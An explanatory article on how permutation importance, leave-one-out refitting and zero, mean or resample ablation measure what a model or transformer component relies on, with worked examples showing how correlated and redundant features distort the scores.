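# Can ablation and permutation importance reveal what a neural network relies on when its features are redundant and correlated?

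## What do ablation and permutation scores measure?

Ablation and permutation importance are used to find out which parts of a machine-learning model matter to what it does. An analyst removes or scrambles one part, runs the model again and measures how much worse it performs. The bigger the drop, the higher the part's score. Permutation importance comes from statistics and is applied to a model's inputs, while ablation is applied to the parts inside a neural network. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) traces the technical use of the word "ablation" to Newell, who proposed removing components from a complex system and observing how its performance changed. The parallel in neuroscience is the selective removal of brain tissue.

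A model here is a function with many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the outputs are close to the known answers on a set of examples, and afterwards the numbers stay fixed. For example, a model might predict how many bicycles a city will rent out on a given day from inputs, called features, such as the temperature, season and humidity. The number of rentals is the target. A loss function assigns a penalty to each wrong prediction, such as the square of the difference between the prediction and the target. The model's error is the average penalty over many days, preferably days not used in training.

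### Scores for input features

To get the permutation importance of temperature, shuffle the temperature column so that each day carries the temperature of some other day. Leave the other columns alone and run the same model again. The rise in error is the score:

$$\mathrm{PFI}_j = \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, \hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[L(Y, \hat f(X))\right]$$

Here $\hat f$ is the trained model, $L$ the loss, $Y$ the target, $\tilde X_j$ the shuffled version of feature $j$, $X_{-j}$ all the other features, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over examples. The notation follows *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026), which describes a software package that computes such scores. A shuffled column keeps the same values, so its mean and spread do not change. It loses only its connection to the target and to the other features.

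Permutation importance dates from 2001, when Breiman's *Random Forests* applied it to large collections of decision trees, called forests. One data set recorded how 435 members of the US Congress had voted on 16 issues, and the forest had to predict each member's party from those votes. Shuffling the fourth vote among members tripled the error. Yet a forest trained on only the fourth vote misclassified 4.3% of members, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

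The formula above subtracts one error from the other, but the score can also be a ratio. Breiman reported the rise as a percentage of the original error. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as the error after switching a feature's values between examples, divided by the original error. A value of 2 means the error doubles, and a value of 1 means it stays the same. In either form, the score applies only to one fitted model. *Permutation feature importance*, a manual page for the software library scikit-learn, warns that a feature that scores low in a bad model could be very important in a good one.

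Leave-one-out with refitting takes the feature away before training. It often goes by the name LOCO, for "leave one covariate out", which it got from Lei and colleagues in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). They train a model $\hat\mu$ on all the features, train another, $\hat\mu_{(-j)}$, on the same examples with column $j$ deleted, and compare the two on a new example:

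$$\Delta_j = |Y - \hat\mu_{(-j)}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|$$

Averaged over many new examples, this measures how much worse a model predicts when it is trained without the feature. In the bicycle example, that means training a model without temperature and comparing its error with the original model's. This requires a new training run for every feature, which is feasible for a small table of data but not for most large networks.

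The two scores can disagree about the same data. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) describes an analyst who trains a random forest on 731 days of bicycle rentals with 12 features. The forest explains about 90% of the variation on test data. Temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since the start of 2011 rank among the top six features under both methods, but in different orders. The difference is not due to a mistake. As Fisher and colleagues point out, refitting compares two models, so the result does not measure how much either of them relies on the feature. They call it "algorithm reliance" because the two models share a training procedure.

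### The parts of a transformer

Ablation involves removing part of a network. This is unusually easy in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because of how their parts fit together.

A transformer takes a text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score for every token that might come next. At each position in the text it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts out as a representation of the token at that position, and every layer then computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and all the layers communicate through it. At any depth it is simply a sum,

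$$\text{stream} = \text{token embedding} + \sum \text{attention head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}$$

taken over the layers so far. Small models have a few hundred numbers per position and large ones tens of thousands. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention layers alternate with multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel and each add their output to the stream. A head moves information between positions, for example by copying a name from early in a sentence to a later point where it is used. An MLP layer works on each position separately. It consists of neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function to that sum, and contributes to the layer's output in proportion to the result.

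Before each layer takes its input from the stream, a normalisation step rescales the list of numbers to a standard size. Removing one component's output from the sum changes the overall size of the stream, which changes how much normalisation rescales the other components' contributions.

After the last layer, one more normalisation and a large matrix convert the stream into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these into probabilities. Much of the work on ablation uses a narrower measure than overall error. For example, GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The logit difference is the logit for "John" minus the logit for "Mary". *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) notes that studies of this kind often use this difference as their measure.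 A component matters by this measure if removing it shrinks the difference.

A component is any part of the network that an experimenter can remove separately, such as a layer, a head, a neuron or a learned feature. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines a learned feature as a direction in the space of the network's internal values that encodes some interpretable property, such as the presence of a curve in an image. In statistics, "feature" instead means a column of input data.

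### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Because the stream is a sum, removing a component amounts to changing one term and letting the rest of the network run. Something has to go in the gap, though, and the three common methods differ only in what that is. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write $\mathcal{M}_A(x, a)$ for the output of model $\mathcal{M}$ on input $x$ when the experimenter sets component $A$ to the value $a$ in place of its normal value $A(x)$. In that notation, with $X'$ for an input drawn at random and independently of $x$:

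| Method | Output of the ablated model | A neuron that gives 2, 3 and 7 on three prompts, ablated on the prompt where it gives 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | $\mathcal{M}_A(x, 0)$ | 0 goes in |
| Mean ablation | $\mathcal{M}_A(x, \mathbb{E}[A(X')])$ | 4, the average, goes in |
| Resample ablation | $\mathcal{M}_A(x, A(X'))$ | the value from a randomly chosen prompt goes in, perhaps 7 |

The score compares the ablated model's performance with the intact model's. Zero is often the harshest of the three options. If a head's output stays near some large constant, later layers adapt to that constant during training. Zeroing the head removes the constant along with any information, and *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this as the reason zeroing even an irrelevant component can disrupt relevant ones in later layers.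 Mean ablation keeps the constant.

For a more controlled form of resample ablation, an experimenter can choose the other input, such as the same sentence with different names, so that the replacement value differs only in the respect under study. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, treat resample ablation as another name for activation patching, the general technique of overwriting internal values in one run with values saved from a run on a different input.

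Resample ablation of an input is the same operation as permutation importance. If the component is the $j$th input itself, so that $A(x) = x_j$, resample ablation runs the model on $x$ with $x_j$ replaced by its value from an independent example and every other input unchanged. The output is $\hat f(\tilde X_j, X_{-j})$, the quantity in the formula for permutation importance. In their review of earlier work, Li and Janson list Breiman's shuffling as resample ablation of a feature.

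The methods still differ in two ways. Permutation importance usually compares the output with the true answer, whereas Li and Janson compare it with the intact network's output. Also, shuffling one input column leaves the other columns unchanged, but ablating a head in the fifth layer changes what later layers compute, because they work from the altered stream. Later components sometimes compensate for the ablated head.

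Neither method retrains the model, unlike leave-one-out with refitting. Hütten and colleagues observe that most experiments called "ablation studies" do involve training, because researchers build the network without some module, train it, and report how much the module was worth. The two kinds of study can give very different impressions of the same part. DETR, a transformer that finds objects in images, lost 3.9 percentage points of average precision when its designers trained a version without an encoder (the half of the network that processes the image). When Hütten and colleagues took a normally trained DETR and zeroed a random half of the weights feeding the encoder's attention, it lost 39 points on a measure of how well the predicted boxes fit the objects. The measures differ, so the factor of ten means little, but a larger drop after training makes sense because a network trained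 without an encoder can learn to manage without one, while a network trained with one gets no further training to adjust to the damage.

### Three meanings of "relies on"

Suppose the bicycle data contain the temperature twice, once in Celsius and once in Fahrenheit, and that rentals go up by about 100 for each degree Celsius. Here are four models that might come out of training:

- The Celsius model multiplies the Celsius reading by 100.
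- The Fahrenheit model converts the Fahrenheit reading to Celsius and multiplies that by 100.
- The averaging model does both and takes the mean.
- The fallback model behaves like the Celsius model, unless the Celsius entry is blank, in which case it behaves like the Fahrenheit model.

All four models make the same prediction on every ordinary day, so they have the same error, and no amount of ordinary test data could tell them apart. Does the model rely on the Celsius reading?

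Relying on a feature can mean that the trained model uses it to calculate the answer on ordinary inputs. The Celsius, averaging and fallback models use the Celsius value this way, but the Fahrenheit model does not. This kind of reliance is a fact about a particular model's inner workings.

Relying on a feature can also mean that the model's performance would fall without it. Shuffling the Celsius column raises the Celsius model's error. It raises the averaging model's error less (a quarter as much, if the loss is squared error) and leaves the Fahrenheit model's error unchanged. Shuffling leaves no blanks to trigger the fallback, so the fallback model keeps using Celsius readings that are now wrong, and its error rises as much as the Celsius model's. If the column is erased instead, the fallback model's error doesn't change. So "without the feature" has no definite meaning until we specify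 what replaces the feature's values. The choice between zero, mean and resample ablation raises the same problem for an attention head or a neuron.

The last meaning is that no other feature contains the information. Whether this is true depends only on the data, not the model, and it is false of the Celsius reading because the Fahrenheit reading contains the same information. Leave-one-out with refitting comes closest to testing it. When the analyst deletes Celsius and trains again, the new model learns to use Fahrenheit with no loss, so the score is zero whichever of the four models the analyst started with. *Leave One Feature Out (LOFO) Importance*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, tries nearly the same test on real bicycle data by adding an exact copy of the temperature column. Temperature had been the most important feature, but with the copy present, both columns score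 almost zero. The chapter adds that it would clearly be wrong to conclude that the new model ignores temperature.

| Model | Computes with Celsius | Error rises when Celsius is shuffled | Error rises when Celsius is deleted and the model refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celsius | yes | yes | no |
| Fahrenheit | no | no | no |
| Averaging | yes | yes, but less | no |
| Fallback | yes | yes (but not if the column is blank) | no |

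If the error of a fixed model changes when one input changes, the model's output must depend on that input, though perhaps only for combinations of inputs that never occur in practice. But the output can also depend on an input without the error changing. The fallback model with a blank column is one example. Another is a model that makes a sensible prediction and then adds a small random number from one of its columns. Shuffling that column changes every prediction but leaves the average error the same. Li and Janson use a similar case to explain why they compare the ablated network's output with the intact network's output. The random column matters under that comparison, but not when predictions are compared with the correct answers.

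A model can also ignore a feature that carries unique information about the target. Ewald and colleagues construct a target whose average depends on one feature and whose spread depends on another. The model that minimises squared error predicts the average, so it ignores the second feature. That feature's permutation importance is zero, even though no other feature could supply the same information about the target.

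Breiman's original paper includes an example, using medical data on diabetes, in which a forest's performance depends on a variable that adds little unique information. Permuting the variables one at a time ranked variable 2 far ahead, followed by variable 8 and then variable 6. Breiman then built forests from chosen variables only. The error was 29.7% with variable 2 alone, 29.4% with variables 2 and 8, and 26.4% with variables 2 and 6. Variable 8 carried some of the same information as variable 2, so it added little to what variable 2 supplied, even though the permutation scores showed that the original forest used it.

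Burk and colleagues make a related distinction between three things an importance score can describe: a fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the process that generated the data. Permutation importance and ablation, as defined here, describe the fitted model. Refitting describes the learning procedure and, with a good enough learner, can also provide information about the data. Someone who asks how a particular trained network arrives at its answers is asking about the fitted model, and usually wants to know what information the network uses in its computation. Permutation and ablation measure how much performance changes under one particular replacement. This change often reflects what the network uses, and there is little reason to expect a mismatch when nothing else in the model can supply the same information.

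### Correlation and redundancy

Correlation means that values move together, while redundancy means that one feature or component can replace another in producing the output. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings are both correlated and redundant, but either property can occur without the other.

The temperatures inside and outside a poorly insulated house might have the same spread and a correlation of 0.9. The heat escaping through the walls, which is the target, depends on the difference between them. The best linear prediction from either temperature alone explains 5% of the variation in that difference, while the two together explain all of it, so neither can replace the other despite their strong correlation.

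The opposite case is a feature that is useless alone but indispensable in combination with another. Ewald and colleagues illustrate this with exclusive or, which is equivalent to predicting whether two fair coins land differently. One coin's result gives no information about the target, but the two results together determine it. If a third feature records whether the coins differ, every pairwise correlation among the three features is zero, even though the third feature and the pair of coins can replace each other perfectly in predicting the target.

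Redundancy can also be one-way. In another of Ewald and colleagues' examples, the target equals one feature exactly, and a second feature is a slightly noisy copy of the first. The copy adds nothing to predictions that already use the original, but adding the original slightly improves predictions made from the copy alone.

Whether two components of a network are redundant depends on how later layers use their outputs. Elhage and colleagues point out that each attention head works with a small slice of the residual stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and that two heads can easily write to slices that don't overlap. Both heads might raise the logit for "John" even though their outputs look unrelated when compared number by number, so a search for components with correlated outputs would not find them.

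## What happens to the scores when inputs share information?

Unlike Celsius and Fahrenheit readings, most related features overlap only partly, as temperature and season do. The amount of overlap affects permutation importance and leave-one-out with refitting very differently. An example with two features shows why.

### Two correlated features

Let the target be the sum of two features and some noise:

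$$y = x_1 + x_2 + \varepsilon$$

The two features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$, so the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line. The noise is independent of both features and has mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. The loss is squared error. Suppose the trained model is exactly the true function, $\hat f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + x_2$. The noise is its only source of error, so its expected loss is $\sigma^2$.

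To get the permutation score of $x_1$, replace it with $x_1'$, the value from some other example. The prediction becomes $x_1' + x_2$, which misses the target by

$$y - (x_1' + x_2) = x_1 - x_1' + \varepsilon$$

The second feature cancels out. The remaining terms are independent, so their variances add up to $1 + 1 + \sigma^2$, and subtracting the original error leaves a score of 2. By symmetry, $x_2$ also scores 2. The correlation does not appear in the calculation, so the scores are the same whether the features are unrelated or nearly identical.

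Half of that score comes from losing the right value of $x_1$ and half from putting in a wrong one. Applying mean ablation to this input, which means replacing $x_1$ with its average of 0, would raise the error by only 1.

For leave-one-out with refitting, delete $x_1$ and train again. The new model has only $x_2$ to work with. The best guess at the missing feature is $r x_2$, so the best model is $(1 + r)x_2$, and it misses the target by $x_1 - r x_2 + \varepsilon$. The variance of $x_1 - r x_2$ is $1 - 2r^2 + r^2$, so the score is

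$$\Delta_1 = \Delta_2 = 1 - r^2$$

Deleting both features leaves a constant as the best model, as Ewald and colleagues note. For squared error, that constant is the average of $y$, so the error is the variance of $y$, which is $2 + 2r + \sigma^2$. Deleting both features therefore raises the error by $2 + 2r$.

| Correlation $r$ | Permutation score, each | Leave-one-out score, each | Sum of the two leave-one-out scores | Cost of dropping both |
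|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.2 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 0.19 | 0.38 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 3.98 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the increases in error from dropping each feature separately add up to 0.38, while dropping both together increases the error by ten times as much. Dropping only one lets refitting raise the other's coefficient from 1 to 1.9, which makes up for most of the loss, but dropping both leaves no coefficient to raise. Each feature scores near zero because the other supplies the same information, an effect called masking.

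The first row has the same individual scores as the row for 0.9, but dropping both features raises the error by only 0.2. With a correlation of −0.9, the two features nearly cancel, so $y$ hardly varies and a constant predicts it almost as well as the full model does. Neither feature is much use without the other, so dropping one raises the error almost as much as dropping both. An analyst therefore can't infer the pair's joint importance from individual scores of either kind. If two features each score 2 under permutation and 0.19 under leave-one-out, dropping both could raise the error by 3.8 or by 0.2.

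### The general formulas

Both results extend to larger models. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, show that in a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected permutation score of a feature with coefficient $\beta_j$ is

$$2\beta_j^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(x_j)$$

Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, prove a more general version for additive models, which apply a separate function $f_j$ to each feature $x_j$ and add up the results. If the model is the true function, the score is $2\,\mathrm{Var}(f_j(x_j))$, which again does not depend on the correlation between features.

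For leave-one-out, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give the linear formula

$$\beta_j^2 \; \mathbb{E}\left[(x_j - \mathbb{E}[x_j \mid x_{-j}])^2\right]$$

The score for $x_j$ is its squared coefficient multiplied by the variance in $x_j$ that the other features don't explain. If the other features predict $x_j$ perfectly, the score is zero however large the coefficient is.

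The formula involves all the other features at once, so pairwise correlations may not reveal the redundancy. Suppose nine features are independent with variance 1, and a tenth is their sum divided by 3. The tenth also has variance 1, and its correlation with each of the others is only 0.33. But the nine together determine it exactly, so its leave-one-out score is zero.

*Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) connects permutation scores to a regression's coefficients and leave-one-out scores to its t-statistics (each coefficient divided by its standard error). In the two-feature example with 101 observations and a noise variance of 1, raising the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.9 lowers each feature's t-statistic from about 10 to about 4.4 but leaves its coefficient at 1.

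### Why permutation scores sometimes fall with correlation

Gregorutti and colleagues also report that permutation scores fall as correlation rises, which seems to contradict their own formula. The explanation lies in what they hold fixed. In the example above, the coefficients stay at 1 while $r$ changes. Gregorutti and colleagues instead fix each feature's covariance with the target at some value $\tau$. A feature owes part of that covariance to its partner, so the more the two overlap, the smaller the coefficient each of them needs:

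$$\beta = \frac{\tau}{1 + r}, \qquad \text{permutation score} = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1 + r}\right)^2$$

With $\tau = 0.7$, the score falls from 0.98 at zero correlation to 0.27 at a correlation of 0.9. In the running example, $\tau$ is $1 + r$, so the two terms cancel and the score is again 2. For $p$ features with pairwise correlation $r$, the denominator becomes $1 - r + pr$, so the scores shrink faster in larger groups. When Gregorutti and colleagues trained random forests on simulated data of this kind, the average scores followed the predicted curves.

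Correlation between features can reverse a ranking. In one example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two features each have a covariance of 0.7 with the target and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent features each have a covariance of 0.6 with the target. The formula gives the first two a score of 0.27 and the other four a score of 0.72, so the two best individual predictors rank last. If the analyst deletes one of the pair and retrains, the other's score rises to 0.98 and it ranks first. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recomputing the scores after each deletion when discarding features step by step.

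### Exact copies

When the correlation reaches 1, the two columns are copies, and the data no longer determine which model training will produce. To keep the numbers simple, let the target now be $y = x + \varepsilon$, with $x_1$ and $x_2$ both equal to $x$. Every model of the form

$$\hat f(x_1, x_2) = w x_1 + (1 - w) x_2$$

predicts $x$, whatever the value of $w$. Shuffling the first copy changes the prediction to $w x' + (1 - w)x$, which adds $w(x - x')$ to the miss. The permutation scores are therefore $2w^2$ for the first copy and $2(1 - w)^2$ for the second.

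The scores are 2 and 0 if the model puts all its weight on the first copy, and 0.5 and 0.5 if it splits the weight evenly. If $w$ is 0.9, the scores are 1.62 and 0.02. The second copy contributes a tenth of every prediction but gets a hundredth of the score a single column would get. The leave-one-out score is zero for both copies in every case.

It might seem that copies would share the credit, so that two equal copies would get half each. In fact they get a quarter each, because the weight enters the score as a square. If a model spreads its weight evenly over $k$ copies, each has weight $1/k$ and scores

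$$\frac{2}{k^2}$$

so that even the sum over all copies is only $2/k$. The credit is diluted as well as divided. With ten copies, each one scores 0.02 and the total is 0.2, compared with 2 for a single column. An unrelated feature with a coefficient of just 0.2 would score 0.08, four times as much as any of the copies, even though the variable behind them has five times its coefficient.

How much each feature's score is diluted depends on the importance measure. With absolute error and no noise, for example, halving a feature's weight would halve its score, so the scores of two copies that share the weight equally would add up to the original score. *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups* (2025) describes a simulation, using its own importance measure, in which two perfectly correlated features each receive half the pair's score.

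### One model among many

The value of $w$ depends on details of training that don't affect the predictions. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared coefficients, so it splits the weight evenly between copies. The lasso penalises the sum of the absolute coefficients, and Gregorutti and colleagues cite research showing that it tends to keep one feature from a correlated group, more or less at random, and discard the rest. Two analysts with the same data could therefore report different scores, one 0.5 and 0.5 and the other 2 and 0, and both would be correct about their own model.

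Models that predict about equally well can rely on different features, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Fisher and colleagues therefore report a range for each feature's importance. They choose a reference model and a tolerance, collect every model in some class whose error exceeds the reference model's by no more than the tolerance, and find the lowest and highest reliance on the feature within that set. If the lowest is large, every good model in the class relies heavily on the feature, and if the highest is small, the analyst can discard it.

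The range can be wide even when no feature is an exact copy of another. In the earlier two-feature example with a correlation of 0.9, if we allow 0.19 of extra error, the model $1.9x_2$ is within the tolerance. It ignores $x_1$, so the permutation score of $x_1$ is 0. The model $2x_1 + 0.1x_2$ is also within the tolerance, but its score for $x_1$ is 7.24, compared with 2 for the true function.

The tolerance in that example is the leave-one-out score, so the score is also the smallest loss of accuracy an analyst must accept to get a model that ignores the feature. At a correlation of 0.99, that loss is 0.02.

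Fisher and colleagues used their range to study COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. They couldn't inspect the tool, so they fitted flexible models to its published scores and asked how much any accurate model could rely on race, sex or unmeasured proxies for them. They concluded that these were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion holds only if at least one of the accurate models relies on these variables as much as COMPAS does. They left computing the range for neural networks as an open problem.

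*The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) adds that a single data set isn't enough to determine the range either, because importance scores computed over a whole set of good models can still change when the data change slightly.

### Trained models

The formulas assume a linear or additive model that has learned the true function. Many analysts come across the problem in random forests, which meet neither condition. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a forest of 100 trees on a standard breast cancer data set. The forest classifies 97% of the test cases correctly, yet shuffling any one feature lowers its accuracy on the training data by at most 0.012, and on the test data the changes look like chance. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that none of the features matters to the forest.

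scikit-learn explains that shuffling a feature has little effect because the model can get the same information from a correlated one. That wording could suggest that the forest switches to another column when one goes bad, but a trained forest is fixed. It goes on using the shuffled column exactly as before. What limits the damage is that the other columns were already contributing. Each tree split considers only a random subset of the features, so the forest spreads its use over all the correlated ones and no single column has much weight.

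Accuracy also misses some of the effect. It changes only when a prediction moves from one class to the other, as Gregorutti and colleagues point out for classification in general. Shuffling a column might weaken the evidence for the right answer in hundreds of cases without changing any prediction.

The scikit-learn example then clusters the features by their correlations, keeps one feature from each cluster and trains a new forest. Its accuracy is again 97%, so the discarded features added almost nothing to what the kept ones could predict. The new forest's permutation scores are easier to interpret, but they don't describe the original forest, which may have used the discarded features in every prediction. A high score for a kept feature also partly reflects information shared across its cluster, since another member might have worked just as well.

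*Feature redundancy, redshift, and class-prior effects in SDSS--WISE photometric classification* (2026) reports the same pattern in a classifier of astronomical objects. Three measures of an object's size have permutation scores of 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.0005. Shuffling all three together gives a score of 0.0021, three times the sum of their separate scores. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) describes the importance of such features as partly "masked" by the features they correlate with.

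### Simulations with known answers

With real data, nobody knows the right scores. Altmann, in *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, a chapter of an online book from LMU Munich, avoids this by simulating data from

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + \varepsilon$$

All four features have variance 1 and matter equally. Altmann drew 1,000 examples at each of five correlations between $x_1$ and $x_2$, from 0 to 0.99, and kept the other features independent. Altmann also included a fifth feature unrelated to the target, and trained a linear model, a random forest and a support vector machine (which predicts from a new example's similarity to the training examples) on repeated random splits of the data. Altmann computed both scores as ratios, so a score of 1 means no effect.

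| Model | Permutation scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at high correlation | Leave-one-out scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at high correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | about level with $x_3$ and $x_4$ | close to 1 |
| Support vector machine | somewhat above $x_3$ and $x_4$ | close to 1 |
| Random forest | clearly above $x_3$ and $x_4$ | close to 1 |

The leave-one-out scores behaved as the formula predicts in all three models. With the support vector machine, $x_1$ and $x_2$ fell so far at a correlation of 0.99 that the irrelevant feature rose in the average ranking. In a second simulation, Altmann raised the coefficient of $x_4$ to 1.2. For the linear model and the support vector machine, a correlation of about 0.5 was then enough to push $x_1$ and $x_2$ below the equally important $x_3$. At a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ a score of 0.75 each and $x_3$ a score of 1.

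The permutation scores matched the theory only in the linear model. In the forest, once the correlation passed 0.5, $x_1$ and $x_2$ had an average rank of about 1.5, and $x_3$ and $x_4$ about 3.5. Even when $x_4$ had the larger coefficient, $x_1$ and $x_2$ could still score higher in the forest. Altmann attributes this to shuffling, which creates combinations of values that were not in the forest's training data.

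So correlated features scored too high in these forests, while no feature scored high in the breast-cancer forest. These results are compatible because the features relate to the target differently. In Altmann's simulation, $x_1$ and $x_2$ each have their own effect on the target, and their combined effect grows with the correlation. In the breast-cancer data, many columns appear to measure much the same thing, so each gets a small share of one effect.

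Altmann's test on real data, which describe house prices in Boston, is closer to the second case. The most important of the six features was the percentage of residents that the data set classes as "lower status", with a permutation ratio of about 4.3. After Altmann added an exact copy of this feature and retrained the forest, the original and the copy each scored about 2.4, and the average number of rooms became the most important feature. A ratio of 1 means no effect, so the increase in error fell from about 3.3 times the unpermuted error to about 1.4 times for each copy, a drop of a little under 60%. Equal division would have meant a drop of 50%, and the formula for two equal weights gives 75%. A forest is not a weighted sum of its features, so there is no reason to expect an exact match.

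When Altmann added noise to the copy, reducing its correlation with the original to 0.88, the scores became 3.3 for the original and 1.2 for the noisy copy. Leave-one-out ranked the status variable a close second before the copy was added (1.75, against 1.8 for the number of rooms), but ranked both versions as unimportant when the exact copy was present.

Bladen and colleagues checked their formulas more systematically on 100 simulated data sets for each combination of correlation, sample size and number of features. The results for linear models matched the formulas almost perfectly. Random forests followed the general trends, but their leave-one-out scores tended to be lower than predicted when the correlation was weak and higher when it was strong, so masking was slightly less complete than in theory.

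In larger problems, masking can hide many features at once. In *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling*, Liu and Zheng (2026) simulated a linear model with 200 observations and 500 features, some of them correlated. Half of the features that affected the target had leave-one-out scores almost indistinguishable from those of pure noise features. Liu and Zheng suggest two possible causes, correlation between features and splitting the data between training and testing, which leaves fewer observations for each.

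### Which kind of reliance does each score track?

Permutation importance tracks whether a fixed model's performance would fall without the feature, which Bladen and colleagues call "predictive sensitivity". Leave-one-out tracks whether the feature carries information that no other feature has, which they call "model necessity". Ewald and colleagues prove that if the models trained with and without the feature are both the best possible for squared error, a non-zero leave-one-out score implies that the feature carries information about the target that all the others together lack.

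If a thermometer starts reporting temperatures from the wrong days, the permutation score estimates how much worse the forecasts will get. If a city is deciding whether to buy the thermometer, and would otherwise train its model without one, the leave-one-out score estimates how much worse its forecasts would be. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.9, the permutation score is 2 and the leave-one-out score is 0.19, which don't conflict because they measure the effects of different changes.

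Statisticians still disagree about how importance scores should behave when features are correlated. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2021), in *Decorrelated Variable Importance*, call the fall in leave-one-out scores "correlation bias", because the score approaches zero as correlation rises while the coefficient stays the same. They later propose the axiom that importance should not depend on a feature's correlation with the others. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes nearly the opposite, that when one feature becomes redundant with another, their importances should collapse accordingly. Permutation importance does not meet this requirement, since its score need not shrink as the correlation approaches 1.

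No score can satisfy both demands. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) argues that whether importance should ignore correlation depends on what the user wants it to measure. That seems right. Verdinelli and Wasserman mainly worry that users will take a score of zero to mean that the prediction does not depend on the feature, which is a problem only for users who want to know about dependence.

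The remaining meaning of reliance is that the model uses the feature to calculate its answers. Leave-one-out does not track this, as the Celsius model showed. Permutation importance does track it in a linear model, where the score is zero only if the coefficient is zero or the feature never varies. But anyone can read a linear model's coefficients directly. Forests and neural networks have no such coefficients, and a low permutation score in them could mean that the model hardly uses a feature or that it uses many similar ones. The breast-cancer forest could not reach 97% accuracy without using some of its columns, so at least some of the near-zero scores belong to columns it uses, but the scores do not show which ones.

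## When do the scores exaggerate importance instead?

Shuffling can also raise a score for reasons that have little to do with importance. In the bicycle data, shuffling the temperature column gives some January days a July temperature. The training data contain no such days, so the model was never trained to make sensible predictions for them, but the score includes its predictions anyway. Statisticians use the term "extrapolation" for prediction in a region without data.

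Some of the examples that shuffling creates are impossible. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model's inputs include gender and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) mention retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

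Strong correlation makes such examples common. In the two-feature example with a correlation of 0.9, the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.45. Shuffling $x_1$ raises it to 1.41. In about a third of the shuffled examples, $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ by more than three times the original standard deviation, compared with about 3 in 1,000 real examples. These examples didn't distort the earlier calculation, but only because the trained model there was the true function everywhere, including where there were no data.

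Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, distinguish two objections to shuffling. The first is that shuffling treats a feature as if it could vary independently of the features it is correlated with. This would be true even if analysts knew the true function, and whether it is acceptable depends on the application. The second is that analysts have only a fitted model, which may differ from the true function away from the data. When it does, its permutation scores are biased estimates of the true function's scores.

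### Ten features with known coefficients

Hooker and Mentch measured this bias by simulating data from a function they had chosen themselves:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \varepsilon$$

Each feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1. The features are independent except for $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation is either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch trained a linear model, a random forest and a neural network with one layer of 20 hidden units on data sets of 2,000 observations. They shuffled each feature in turn, ranked the scores from 1 (least important) to 10, and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations. A correct ranking orders the features by the size of their coefficients, with $x_1$ to $x_5$ tied.

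With a correlation of 0, all three kinds of model ranked the features correctly, including the tie. With a correlation of 0.9, only the linear models did. The forests and the neural networks ranked $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is larger.

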